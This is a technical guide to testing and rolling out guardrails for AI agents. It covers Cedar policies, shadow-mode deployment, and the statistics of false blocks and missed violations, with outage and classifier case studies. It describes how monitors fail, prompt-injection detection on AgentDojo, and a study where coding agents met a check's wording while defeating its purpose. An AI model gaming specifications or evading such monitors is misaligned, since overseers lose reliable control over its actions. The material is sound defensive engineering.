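The proof relies on several assumptions. Amounts can't be negative, or a "refund" of minus $100 would lower the recorded total and allow another real refund. The guardrail must finish each check and update before it starts the next, and the recorded total must match what the payment service actually paid. *Token Budgets* (2026) states similar assumptions for a proven cap on what an agent spends on language model calls. The program reserves an upper estimate of each call's cost and refuses any call that would exceed the cap. That proof holds only if the estimate is high enough and the provider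 respects the output length limit, and a mid-session price rise can invalidate it.

### How Amazon built Cedar

Amazon used both proof and differential testing to build Cedar, a language for writing access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, and a request goes through only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Disselkoen and colleagues first wrote a simple model of the language in Lean and proved, for example, that a prohibition always overrides a permission and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They then wrote the version for customers in Rust, a mainstream programming language, and compared it with the model on millions of generated rules and requests.

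They decided against shipping the Lean version itself because few developers know Lean and the code it generates is hard to debug. The Lean model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the Rust code, so it is short enough for people to read as a specification. The proofs take another 5,714 lines.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | The validator could run forever on some inputs |
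| Differential tests of Rust against Lean | 10 | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses |
| Property-based tests of the Rust code | 11 | The formatter dropped some comments |

These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because each method covered different parts of the system. The parser, which reads the text of a policy, has no Lean model, and property-based tests found six bugs in it. Some differential tests exposed errors in the Lean model, which had wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another case, the two versions measured the length of text in different units. The developers removed the feature because they concluded it would confuse users.

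Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the generated tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators never or rarely produced, including the endless loop that the proofs caught. Three involved malformed text, but the generators wrote only well-formed policies. The other three were in functions that no test called. Running every line of code didn't help much. One generator achieved this, but 35.5% of the conditions it wrote in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

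AWS now uses the Cedar language for agents' permissions in the gateway that has been generally available since March 2026. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so a program can translate Cedar rules into formulas and analyze all possible requests at once. *Cedar* (2024), which introduced the language, describes a translation into a form of logic in which a program can always compute the answers to questions about those requests.

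AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows what this analysis can find in a customer's rules. One sample rule never permits a refund because it requires the customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, which is impossible. In another example, someone adds a condition to an exception, and the rule then permits more, although the change looks like a tightening. The analysis finds an order that the new version permits and the old one blocked, for 73 items of a limited edition. If the analysis finds a logical error when a customer attaches rules to a gateway, the operation fails.

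Standard Cedar rules consider only the current request, which makes them easy to analyse but unable to stop the split refund. If an engineer passed the customer's total in with each call, the agent would be reporting its own spending, because it supplies the tool's inputs. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can keep a running total under a budget, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. However, InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions that depend on past events.

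The obstacle to checking a simple cap in advance seems to be a lack of tools. Ray proves that a computer can in principle determine whether a cap per recipient could ever block anything, as long as the cap's counters only go up. No general procedure exists for rules with two counters that can also go down. Ray's first result therefore doesn't cover a limit that subtracts cancelled refunds from the total, although a guardrail could still enforce that limit.

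Dogwood's rules can use only the history of the current policy session. If each conversation is a separate session, a customer who gets $150 today can come back tomorrow for another $150, and a test limited to one conversation won't catch this.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

A rule that has been checked can still fail if nobody checks the code that supplies its data. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its software on Windows computers, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges that the update caused "a widespread outage". Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software was online again.

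The software, known as a sensor, compares activity on a computer with rules that arrive as data files, so CrowdStrike can add rules without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch dating from February. A new type of rule declared 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20.

The tests missed this because every rule they used had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The automated tests were 12 fixed cases, with rule data that staff had selected by hand. The new type also passed a stress test, and the first several rules of that type worked on customers' machines. One of the rules sent on 19 July was the first to require a particular value in the twenty-first field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and because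 part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashed.

CrowdStrike also had a validator that checked rules before release, but it was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 declared fields, so it did not detect the error. The build process now compares the number of declared fields with the number supplied, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading it. Automated tests now put a specific value in every field, and CrowdStrike tests each new rule instead of only the first of its type. It also adopted staged releases and hired two outside firms to review the code.

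A refund guardrail could fail in much the same way. If every test leaves the currency blank, the code that reads it may never run until the first customer asks for euros. If that code crashes, a guardrail that fails open will let the refund through, and one that fails closed will block it. The team should crash the guardrail on purpose to find out which it does.

### When the specification is wrong

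All these methods compare a rule with its specification, and none can show that the specification matches the policy. Suppose the finance department wanted a limit of $200 per customer per year, and an engineer wrote "per day". The tests would pass, the two implementations would agree and the proof would succeed, but a customer could collect $200 every day. The telecom rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue would also have passed any test based on the misreading that produced it. It helps if the policy's owner writes down the correct decision for a sample of past refunds before seeing the code's output.

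An agent can also follow a specification's wording while defeating its purpose. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested this with five coding agents. Each saw a task's stated purpose and a finished piece of work, but not the program that checked it. The agents had to edit the work so that it met the requirement's wording but not its purpose. To get past a check for mandatory clauses in a confidentiality agreement, agents kept the heading and reversed the obligation under it. In three unrelated tasks, they deleted the faulty item instead of repairing it. Similarly, a refund agent barred from refunding $300 might offer a $300 voucher if the specification mentions only refunds.

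Some policies can't be enforced by any guardrail that has to decide before an action takes place. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The confirmation could always still come later, so the guardrail can never establish that the rule has been broken, and it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. A deadline would make the rule checkable, but after a missed confirmation the guardrail could still only refuse further actions.

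Ray's guarantees also depend on the guardrail receiving accurate facts. A daily cap, for example, needs a trustworthy clock, which Ray places outside the guardrail. When a fact comes from a classifier, the guarantee becomes only an error rate for the kind of material tested.

That rate can change sharply with the material. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, on a curated set of 60 tool calls. It flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the 35 malicious instructions, with a false-block rate of 10%. A team that tracked only false blocks would hardly have noticed the change. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match the actions an agent's policy forbids. The AgentDojo test used bare instructions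 without the surrounding conversation or the resulting tool calls, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would perform in a live agent.

### What to pass before live traffic

The next step is usually to run the guardrail on live traffic in observe-only mode. Depending on how engineers connected it, a crash or a delay could still hold up real customers. Before that step, a deterministic guardrail like the one for refunds should pass these tests:

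1. **Clauses.** Every clause has at least one case that complies and one that doesn't, and the policy's owner has confirmed the expected verdicts. The cases include a $300 reversal of a duplicate charge.
2. **Limits.** The guardrail gives the right verdict at $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01, and for zero, negative and missing amounts and another currency.
3. **Fields.** The refund tool sends the fields and types that the rule expects, and at least one test puts a specific value in each field.
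4. **Sequences.** Thousands of generated sequences, many with repeated refunds to one customer, produce no overpayment and no block of a permitted refund. Some of them spread the refunds over several conversations.
5. **Timing.** When two $150 refunds arrive at once, only one goes out. A payment with an unknown outcome counts towards the limit.
6. **Second version.** A separately written version agrees on every generated case, or someone has explained and settled each disagreement.
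7. **Sabotage.** Disabling any clause makes at least one test fail for the expected reason, and so does switching the rule off in a copy of the live settings.
8. **Breakdown.** After a deliberate crash, a timeout and a lost connection to the payment records, the guardrail fails open or closed as the company chose, and somebody gets an alert.
9. **Assumptions.** If the team relies on a proof, each assumption has a test or an alarm, such as a daily comparison of the recorded totals with the payment service's own records.
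10. **The whole path.** The main cases also pass when they start with the agent's request and end at a test copy of the payment service, under the settings that the live system will use.

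## Running a guardrail without letting it block

Real customers send calls that engineers didn't think to write or generate for their tests. For example, a customer may have paid for an order twice, once by card and once through a payment app. The two charges look unrelated in the records, so the guardrail doesn't recognise the duplicate. Observe-only mode lets a team find such cases before the guardrail blocks anyone.

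### From a live refund to a reviewed log entry

Suppose the refund guardrail has passed its tests, and the policy's owner has decided that the $200 limit covers a calendar month. A customer who received $150 on Monday asks for another $150 on Thursday.

1. The agent calls the refund tool with the customer, the order and the amount.
2. The tool passes the call to the guardrail, which adds $150 to the recorded total and returns "block", because $300 is over the limit.
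3. The tool writes the verdict to a log, along with the total and the clause that the refund would break.
4. The tool pays the $150 anyway.
5. Someone on the support team later compares the log entry with the customer's record and labels it a correct block or a false one.

Here the guardrail runs in place, on the real request. The AWS gateway also evaluates its logging rules alongside its enforcing rules before it answers the agent, but ignores the logging rules' results when it decides. A team can instead send a copy of each request to a guardrail on a separate machine. A slow or crashing guardrail then can't hold up a refund, but the team doesn't learn how much delay the guardrail would add. The copy may also arrive after the payment has changed the customer's total.

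Some teams observe only a sample of traffic, a practice Pal and colleagues describe at Uber. Sampling calls works for a check that looks at one message at a time. A check on a customer's total refunds needs every refund that customer has received, so the refund team would have to sample customers instead.

Reviewers can't read every log entry, so they need to know which ones matter. AWS's count of changed decisions helps because it leaves out calls that another rule already blocks. However, AWS compares each logging rule only with the enforcing rules, so a team that starts enforcing two new rules together hasn't observed their combined effect.

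*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a fixed-rule guardrail for company agents, suggests that reviewers look at cases where the guardrail's verdict differs from existing practice. On the refund team, these would include refunds that support staff have always paid but the guardrail would block, and refunds that staff have refused but the guardrail would allow. It also suggests measuring the reviewers' workload, because if too many harmless cases reach them, they may start approving mechanically, or colleagues may find a way around the check.

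### What live traffic reveals

Running a guardrail without letting it block is a good way to find requests it would wrongly block, because each one leaves a log entry that someone can check. It also reveals differences between the test data and the live data. Hospitals run similar tests of medical AI, called silent trials. The model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output.

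A silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital exposed a fault that earlier tests had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. In the original test it scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 means it ranked every obstructed kidney above every unobstructed one and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50 and, at the chosen threshold, labelled every kidney as obstructed.

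The main cause of the lower score was the image format. The model had learned from JPEG files, but the new images were PNG files. When the developers saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the score rose to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. After the developers retrained the model with the new cases included, it scored 0.91 on a second group of patients. A similar mismatch could make a refund rule fail if the test copy of the payment service gives amounts in dollars and the live service gives them in cents.

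*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such models inside a hospital's records system, points to another fault that silent running can uncover. Developers sometimes exclude cases from a test set based on information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. A refund team would make this mistake if it tested its guardrail only on past orders that never led to a dispute, because it has to judge a refund before anyone knows whether a dispute will follow.

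Running a guardrail without letting it block also shows how long each check takes and what it costs under real load. Teams need to log checks that fail to reach a verdict separately. AWS has a metric for requests on which it could only partly evaluate the logging rules, and recommends setting an alarm for when the rate stays high.

### What the log leaves out

Because the guardrail hasn't blocked any refunds, the log can't show how customers would react to a refusal. Some would send proof of the duplicate charge, and others would call or switch to another company. Similarly, *DEPLOYR* argues that the final test of a medical model is what happens to patients when clinicians act on its output, which accuracy on live cases doesn't measure.

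A guardrail that only logs also can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested agents with no monitoring, with a guardrail that only logged, and with one that blocked. The instructions, tool descriptions and tool responses were the same in the first two conditions, so the model had no sign that a guardrail existed. With the blocking guardrail, the only sign was a failed call. The log from a logging guardrail is therefore a good record only of what an agent attempts when nothing stops it.

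For a rule with a running total, even the count of would-be blocks can be wrong. Suppose the customer who received $150 on Monday and $150 on Thursday asks for $40 on Saturday. The observing guardrail logs a second "block" because the customer has already received $300. A blocking guardrail would have stopped only the Thursday refund, because the total would then have stayed at $150 and the $40 would have been within the limit. The team can correct for this by keeping a second total that includes only the refunds the guardrail would have allowed, though this still assumes that the customer and the agent would have made the same requests after a refusal.

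The totals can also cause unexpected blocks on the day the team turns on blocking. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a company gateway where a new spending rule counts everything already spent in the current period, so it can block people at once. Administrators can first test a draft rule against current usage. The refund team could likewise count the customers who are already over $200 this month, or turn the rule on at the start of a month.

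A team that reviews only the would-be blocks won't see the violations the guardrail approved, so it also needs to label a sample of the approvals. Medical teams often skip the equivalent check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most papers reported technical measures such as precision and recall, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. The field has no clear guidelines for running these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

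### How a simulated rule took down Cloudflare

A guardrail in observe-only mode can still break the system it runs on, because its checks have to run. On 2 July 2019, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, released a new firewall rule that exhausted the processors handling web traffic on its machines worldwide. They meant the rule to run in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's name for observe-only, which the company uses to measure a rule's false blocks and missed violations (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*).

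The rule looked for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. It contained a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. In simplified form, the pattern meant "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching program tries different ways to divide the text between the first two parts, and the number of attempts grows much faster than the length of the text. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps for the text "x=x" and 555 when twenty x's follow the equals sign.

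Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages for 27 minutes. Early in the outage, a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the network had lost 80% of its traffic. The engineers identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00, 18 minutes after the release. They couldn't turn it off until 14:07, partly because their control panel depended on the network that had failed.

The rule had passed its tests, which sent a large collection of requests to the firewall to confirm that it blocked attacks and let harmless traffic through. The tests didn't measure processor use. A separate protection would have limited the damage, but engineers had mistakenly removed it some weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

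Cloudflare released most of its software in stages, first to a site only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to all kinds of customers in a few locations. Firewall rules skipped these stages so the company could respond quickly to new attacks. This rule wasn't urgent, but the procedure still allowed engineers to send it everywhere within seconds.

Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes, and Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) adds that Cloudflare ran simulated rules on the same machines as enforced ones. If the simulated rules had run on separate machines, the pattern would have overloaded only those. Cloudflare restored the missing protection, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns and planned to add processor measurements to its tests. It also decided to release new rules in stages, except during an active attack.

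Turning off a tool that only observes can also cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers disabled an internal tool that tested firewall rules without affecting customer traffic. They used an emergency switch that they had never applied to that type of rule. The switch skipped the test rules correctly, but later code tried to read their results, which didn't exist, and crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. The change had again reached the whole network within seconds.

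For the refund guardrail, the simplest precaution is a time limit. If the guardrail hasn't returned a verdict within, say, 100 milliseconds, the refund tool pays the refund and logs "no verdict". The limit has to be in the refund tool because a frozen guardrail can't enforce its own. The team should also start with a small share of customers and practise switching the guardrail off, using a method that still works when the guardrail has overloaded the other systems.

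### A detector with promotion criteria set in advance

A team eventually has to decide whether the guardrail has run without blocking for long enough. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes how Wu and Claude made that decision about a detector they had built. Once a day, the detector checks the digests and analyses that Wu's personal assistant writes for errors that a language model has turned into believable text, like the invented crisis at Hugging Face.

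The detector monitors the assistant but can't block anything. In what the study calls enforcing mode, its verdicts lower the assistant's quality scores and alert a person. A false alarm does less harm than wrongly refusing a customer's refund, but deciding when to switch modes raises the same problem as deciding when a guardrail may block.

Five fixed signals do the first check. Wu based them on faults found in the assistant's past work.

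| Signal | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Error text | Error codes, web status messages or retry notices inside content for the user |
| Overstated source | A blog or social media post presented with phrases such as "research shows" |
| Known fabrication | The exact wording of an earlier invention, such as the announcement of a software release that never happened |
| Forced comparison | A claim that something in one field "is essentially" something in another, without the required evidence label |
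| Empty structure | The same filler three or more times, or headings with no text under them |

If a signal fires, a language model reads the document and gives a second opinion. It has to quote its evidence word for word. A program then searches the document for each quotation and discards any it can't find. If no quotations remain, the verdict counts as clean.

Before live use, Wu tested the fixed signals alone on 14 documents. They caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound documents. Each of the six failures got through when Wu disabled the relevant signal. The signals missed all four failures of types they didn't cover, including an invented conference acceptance and an error message that the assistant had paraphrased.

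Wu had designed the signals around the same known failures used in the test, so the perfect score on them confirms only that the detector would catch a repeat. Four sound documents are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged a third of all sound documents would still correctly pass all four about one time in five. Wu judged that a program reading finished documents, as this detector does, could have caught three of 24 past failures by the assistant, and perhaps another five. The other 16 left nothing in the text to find.

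The detector first ran on live output on 29 June 2026, and the signal for empty structure immediately raised a false alarm. About ten of the assistant's sources had a star-rating field, and the signal counted the repeated stars as filler. In enforcing mode, this alarm would have recurred every day. The developers changed the rule the same day so that it applied only to repeated descriptive text, and reran the offline tests. The official observation period began on 30 June and lasted 26 days, and the detector flagged nothing in that time.

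Before reading the data from that period, the developers had written down three criteria for switching to enforcing mode:

1. No systematic pattern of false alarms remains unfixed.
2. The detector has either made at least one confirmed catch or gone through the period without an alarm.
3. A day without alarms costs almost nothing in calls to a language model.

They checked the criteria on 24 July, found that the detector met all three, and switched it to enforcing mode the next day. They planned to study the 14 days from 26 July to 8 August. They excluded the first day because the program didn't start recording its mode until partway through that day, and they had no data for the last day because the computer was off. On the remaining 12 days, the detector again flagged nothing.

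With no alarms, precision is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. The developers had committed in advance to reporting a period without alarms as a lack of evidence, and Wu did so instead of using the more flattering "no false alarms in 12 days". Enforcing mode continued after the study, and by 5 October it had produced another 56 daily records without an alarm.

### A switch that was not connected

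The detector also had faults. Wu's incident log lists ten by the end of the study, and two would have made the change of mode meaningless.

In one case, the launch script never loaded the setting meant to turn blocking on. Nobody noticed during the observation period because the program observed by default. It would have kept observing even after the developers changed the setting to "on". They found the problem only because they traced the setting through to the program before changing it.

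The other fault appeared on the first day of enforcing mode. A language model sets the assistant's quality score after receiving a list of problems found that day. The program added the detector's verdicts to this list only after writing the request to the model, so they could not affect the score. The report still stated that they did. An audit of the code found the mistake the same day. There were no verdicts to add, so the fault did not change the scores and nobody could have discovered it from them.

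A third fault added false data to the detector's score history. The detector's automated tests ran on the same computer as the live assistant and recorded invented failures in that history about three times a day for roughly two months. The developers found these entries when they collected the data for their decision.

Running the detector normally revealed almost none of its faults. People found them by auditing the code, tracing data and reading its reports sceptically. A refund team can check more directly whether the switch between observing and enforcing is connected, by using a test account to request a forbidden refund in each mode. While the guardrail is observing, the refund should go out and the log should record a "block". Once it is enforcing, it should stop the refund.

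### Do criteria set in advance solve the problem?

Wu argues that builders want their detector to succeed, so they tend to read unclear results as a reason to switch it on. Wu also describes the opposite bias. Useful defences in the same system had stayed in observe-only mode because people feared false alarms. If the team sets the rules before anyone sees the results, neither bias can change how it reads them.

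The study supports part of this. The rules clearly affected what Wu reported, excluding a day that Wu had been tempted to include and ruling out a flattering precision figure. Their effect on the decision is harder to see, because the criteria were so easy to meet. A stub that always returned "clean" would have met all three, since it would have raised no false alarms, stayed silent throughout the period and cost nothing. The offline tests show that the detector wasn't a stub, but they weren't among the criteria and couldn't confirm that the live program was reading everything it should.

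On 28 September an audit found that the detector read only the last of the day's entries for any source that ran more than once a day. The fault had been there from the start, so the 26 clean days and the 12 that followed covered only part of the text.

The detector's silence didn't mean that the assistant was free of errors, either. On 18 August Wu noticed that the assistant's nightly analysis had invented a credibility label and rated a social media source too highly. None of the five signals could detect this, so Wu added a sixth that day. The study's rules count a failure that a person finds first as a miss by the detector, although this one came after the official period.

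According to the study's abstract, the analysis rules were set before the enforcing period began. According to the detailed account, they were set on 31 July, five days after the period began but before anyone had read the data. The later date probably made no difference here, since there were no alarms to interpret. But a team that relies on rules set in advance should be able to show when it set them.

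The tracing that exposed the unconnected switch was valuable, but a team could do it without registering any criteria. Wu didn't compare the system with a similar one whose builders decided without fixed criteria, so the study can't show that such criteria led to a better decision. It covers one assistant and one developer, who also judged the results. Claude helped build the detector and drafted the paper. Wu acknowledges these limits, and made the detector, test cases and written rules public so that others can repeat the offline tests.

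The case for fixing the criteria first is still a good one, because it costs little and makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But a team that wants to pass can write an easy test. The criteria should therefore include something that a silent or broken guardrail would fail, and someone who didn't build it should approve them. For the refund guardrail, the head of customer support and someone from finance could agree on the following before the log opens:

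- **Coverage.** Every refund that the payment service paid has a verdict in the log.
- **A planted violation.** Each day a test account asks for two $150 refunds, and the guardrail marks the second "block".
- **False blocks.** Support staff have reviewed every would-be block over four weeks, at most one in ten was false, and no cause of false blocks that occurred more than once remains unfixed.
- **Delay.** The guardrail answers 99% of calls within 100 milliseconds.
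- **Changes.** If an engineer changes the rule, the four weeks start again.

The figures are examples, and a company that cares more about fraud than about waiting customers would choose others. The last criterion prevents a team from enforcing a different rule from the one it tested. This can easily happen. For example, the sample command in AWS's manual lowers a filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 in the same step that turns on blocking. A team that wants the lower threshold can restart the observation period at 0.65, or use recorded scores to find and review the additional requests it would have blocked.

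### The cost of waiting

An obvious objection to Wu's second criterion is that it favors guardrails that flag nothing. Wu accepts that the live data can't show whether a detector had nothing to catch or can't catch anything, so a lack of flags is almost no evidence that blocking will protect the company. It is some evidence that blocking won't disrupt customers, because if the guardrail read all the traffic and would have blocked none of it, turning on blocking would have changed nothing during that period. AWS reasons in the same way when it treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that a rule won't block current traffic.

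Waiting for the guardrail to catch a real violation before letting it block may not be practical, because serious violations can be rare and the guardrail won't stop any that happen in the meantime. Wu could also return the detector to observation by changing one setting, which made it easier to justify letting it block early. That is harder to justify when a guardrail's mistakes can't be undone, as when it might block an urgent medical request.

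When the log shows actions the guardrail would have blocked, a team can estimate the effect of waiting another month to turn blocking on. Suppose the refund guardrail would have blocked 40 refunds last month. Reviewers find that 30 were violations, with an average overpayment of $100, and ten were legitimate. Another month of observation would cost the company about $3,000 and spare about ten customers a wrongful refusal. If a person can approve a wrongly blocked refund within an hour, the company should probably start blocking. If only ten of the 40 were violations, blocking would save about $1,000 but inconvenience 30 customers, and fixing the rule first would make more sense.

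Observation can also become permanent because nobody decides to end it. In late 2013, attackers stole the data of up to 110 million customers of the US retailer Target, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Press reports at the time said that Target's security software could delete malware automatically, but that the company's security team had turned this function off. Specialists told reporters that most users did the same because the software sometimes mistook harmless data for an attack and could halt a company's email. Their caution was reasonable, but it made protection depend on someone responding to each alert.

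A deadline makes it harder to leave a guardrail in observation mode by default. DMARC is a standard that lets an organisation tell mail servers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from its address. eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* explains that organisations use its observation stage to find outside services that legitimately send mail on their behalf. They can then have suspicious messages sent to the spam folder, and finally have them rejected. CISA's *BOD 18-01* ordered US federal agencies to reach the final stage within one year.

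The share of agencies using DMARC rose from 34% to 47% between November and December 2017, according to eWEEK, but SecurityWeek (2018) reported that many still missed the October 2018 deadline. A deadline also pressures a team to start blocking before it has fixed the false blocks. The refund team could instead set a date by which a named person must either turn on blocking, extend the observation for a stated reason, or abandon the rule.

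## Measuring false blocks and missed violations on live traffic

The team can calculate the block rate from the refund guardrail's log without extra work. This is the share of requests that the guardrail blocked, or would have blocked while it was only observing. It isn't an error rate, because it counts correct and false blocks together and leaves out missed violations.

Let b be the base rate, r the recall, and f the false-block rate, meaning the share of legitimate requests that the guardrail blocks. Then

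block rate = r × b + f × (1 − b).

The log gives only the left side, and many combinations of r, b and f produce the same total. A 1% block rate could come from a perfect guardrail on traffic where 1% of requests are violations, or from a broken one that blocks every hundredth request regardless of content.

Companies still cite block rates as evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure is Gusto's own count of session transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The count alone doesn't support either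 half of the claim, because someone would have to check the blocked actions to learn how many were dangerous.

A low block rate limits false blocks. If a guardrail blocks 0.05% of requests, it can't wrongly block more than 5 in 10,000. But a low block rate doesn't limit missed violations, since a stub that never blocks misses all of them.

### Why most blocks can be false

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is a violation. The guardrail catches 90% of violations and blocks 1% of legitimate actions.

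| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate actions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocks are correct, a precision of 8.3%. The guardrail classifies 99.0% of all actions correctly, but a stub that allows every action would score 99.9%.

Catching every violation would raise the guardrail's precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If 1 in 100 actions were violations, the original guardrail would have a precision of 48%. A precision figure from a pilot with many violations therefore won't hold for ordinary customers.

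Measuring false blocks takes fairly little labeling. Reviewers can label a random sample of 300 blocks, of which about 275 would be false in this example. Because nearly all the traffic is legitimate, the team can divide the estimated number of false blocks by all traffic and get very close to the true false-block rate.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the support team collects 300 past refunds that it knows were legitimate, and the guardrail blocks none of them. The true false-block rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of no false blocks in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

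(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 300 legitimate refunds, the bound is 1%, the same as the false-block rate in the example above. A guardrail that would wrongly block 9,990 actions in a million therefore passes this test about one time in 20. With 3,000 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.1%, or about 1,000 false blocks in a million actions.

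Other methods give slightly different bounds. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), which tests security controls for AI agents, uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for uncertainty about a proportion. For no false blocks in 10,000 cases, it gives an upper bound of 3.84 in 10,000, compared with 3 from the rule of three. The Wilson interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

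The choice of formula usually matters less than whether the cases are independent. Three hundred refunds copied from one template may all pass for the same reason, in which case the team learns little more from them than from one refund. *Architectural Obsolescence* generated its test requests from templates and cautions that the result covers only the kind of material the controls were designed for.

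### Finding what the guardrail missed

Missed violations are much harder to measure. In the example, the 989,110 allowed actions include 100 missed violations, about 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who reads a random sample of 10,000 allowed actions will find one on average, and has a 36% chance of finding none. At a minute per action, reading the sample takes about four working weeks.

Even if the reviewer finds exactly one violation, the 95% interval for the number of misses in the whole million runs from about 3 to 550, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to almost 100%. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 legitimate actions as a violation will also report ten legitimate actions as misses for each real miss, so a second person has to check every find.

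In **stratified review**, reviewers read a larger share of the cases where violations are more likely. Suppose 10,000 of the allowed refunds went to customers who had several refunds that month, and these include 80 of the 100 misses. Reviewers read 1,000 of these refunds and 9,000 of the others. They will find about eight violations instead of one. Because they read a tenth of the risky group, they multiply by ten and estimate 80 misses there. They will probably find none among the other refunds, where, by the rule of three, there could still be up to 326 misses.

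The method is biased towards violations that the team already suspects. A new kind of fraud by first-time customers would fall in the large group, where the team reviews only a small share of cases. If the team stops sampling that group, it will never see the fraud. The team also has to weight the results by the size of each group. Otherwise, eight violations in 10,000 reviews would give a miss rate eight times the real one.

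With **planted violations**, the team doesn't have to search for violations because it already knows the right answers. If the guardrail blocks 95 of 100 planted violations, its recall on that kind of violation is about 95%. But the team can plant only violations it has thought of, and made-up cases may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The figure also includes attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic to guide the improvements. On attacks that Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

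Planted cases can also distort the other measures. If the team adds 1,000 of them to the million actions and forgets to remove them from the count, precision appears to rise from 8.3% to 15%. And a guardrail may react to the test itself. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, one monitor treated 60 requests a minute from one user as suspicious. The test program sent about 250 a second, so the monitor was correct to raise alarms, but the results table lists them as false alarms.

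**Incident reports** come from customers, accountants, banks and staff. They reveal real violations that no reviewer would have thought to look for, but only those that someone noticed and reported. A count of reports therefore gives a minimum number of misses. If the bank's disputes reveal 12 misses in the example, recall can't be above 98.7%.

Two lists of missed violations can be used to estimate roughly how many are on neither. Suppose an audit finds 20 missed violations, a stratified review finds 15, and five are on both lists. The review found a quarter of the audit's cases. If it also found a quarter of all missed violations, there were about 60 in total, 30 of them on neither list. The estimate is usually too low, because blatant violations tend to be on both lists.

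### Comparing two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Published rates often have different denominators. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points for the 2025 generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for the next generation and contrasts it with 0.38%.

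| Figure | What it counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points (2025) | Extra refusals compared with the same model without classifiers; chemical-weapons rules only | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai |
| 0.05% (2026) | Queries that the classifiers would have refused; rules for all four kinds of weapon | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in observe-only mode; number of queries not given |

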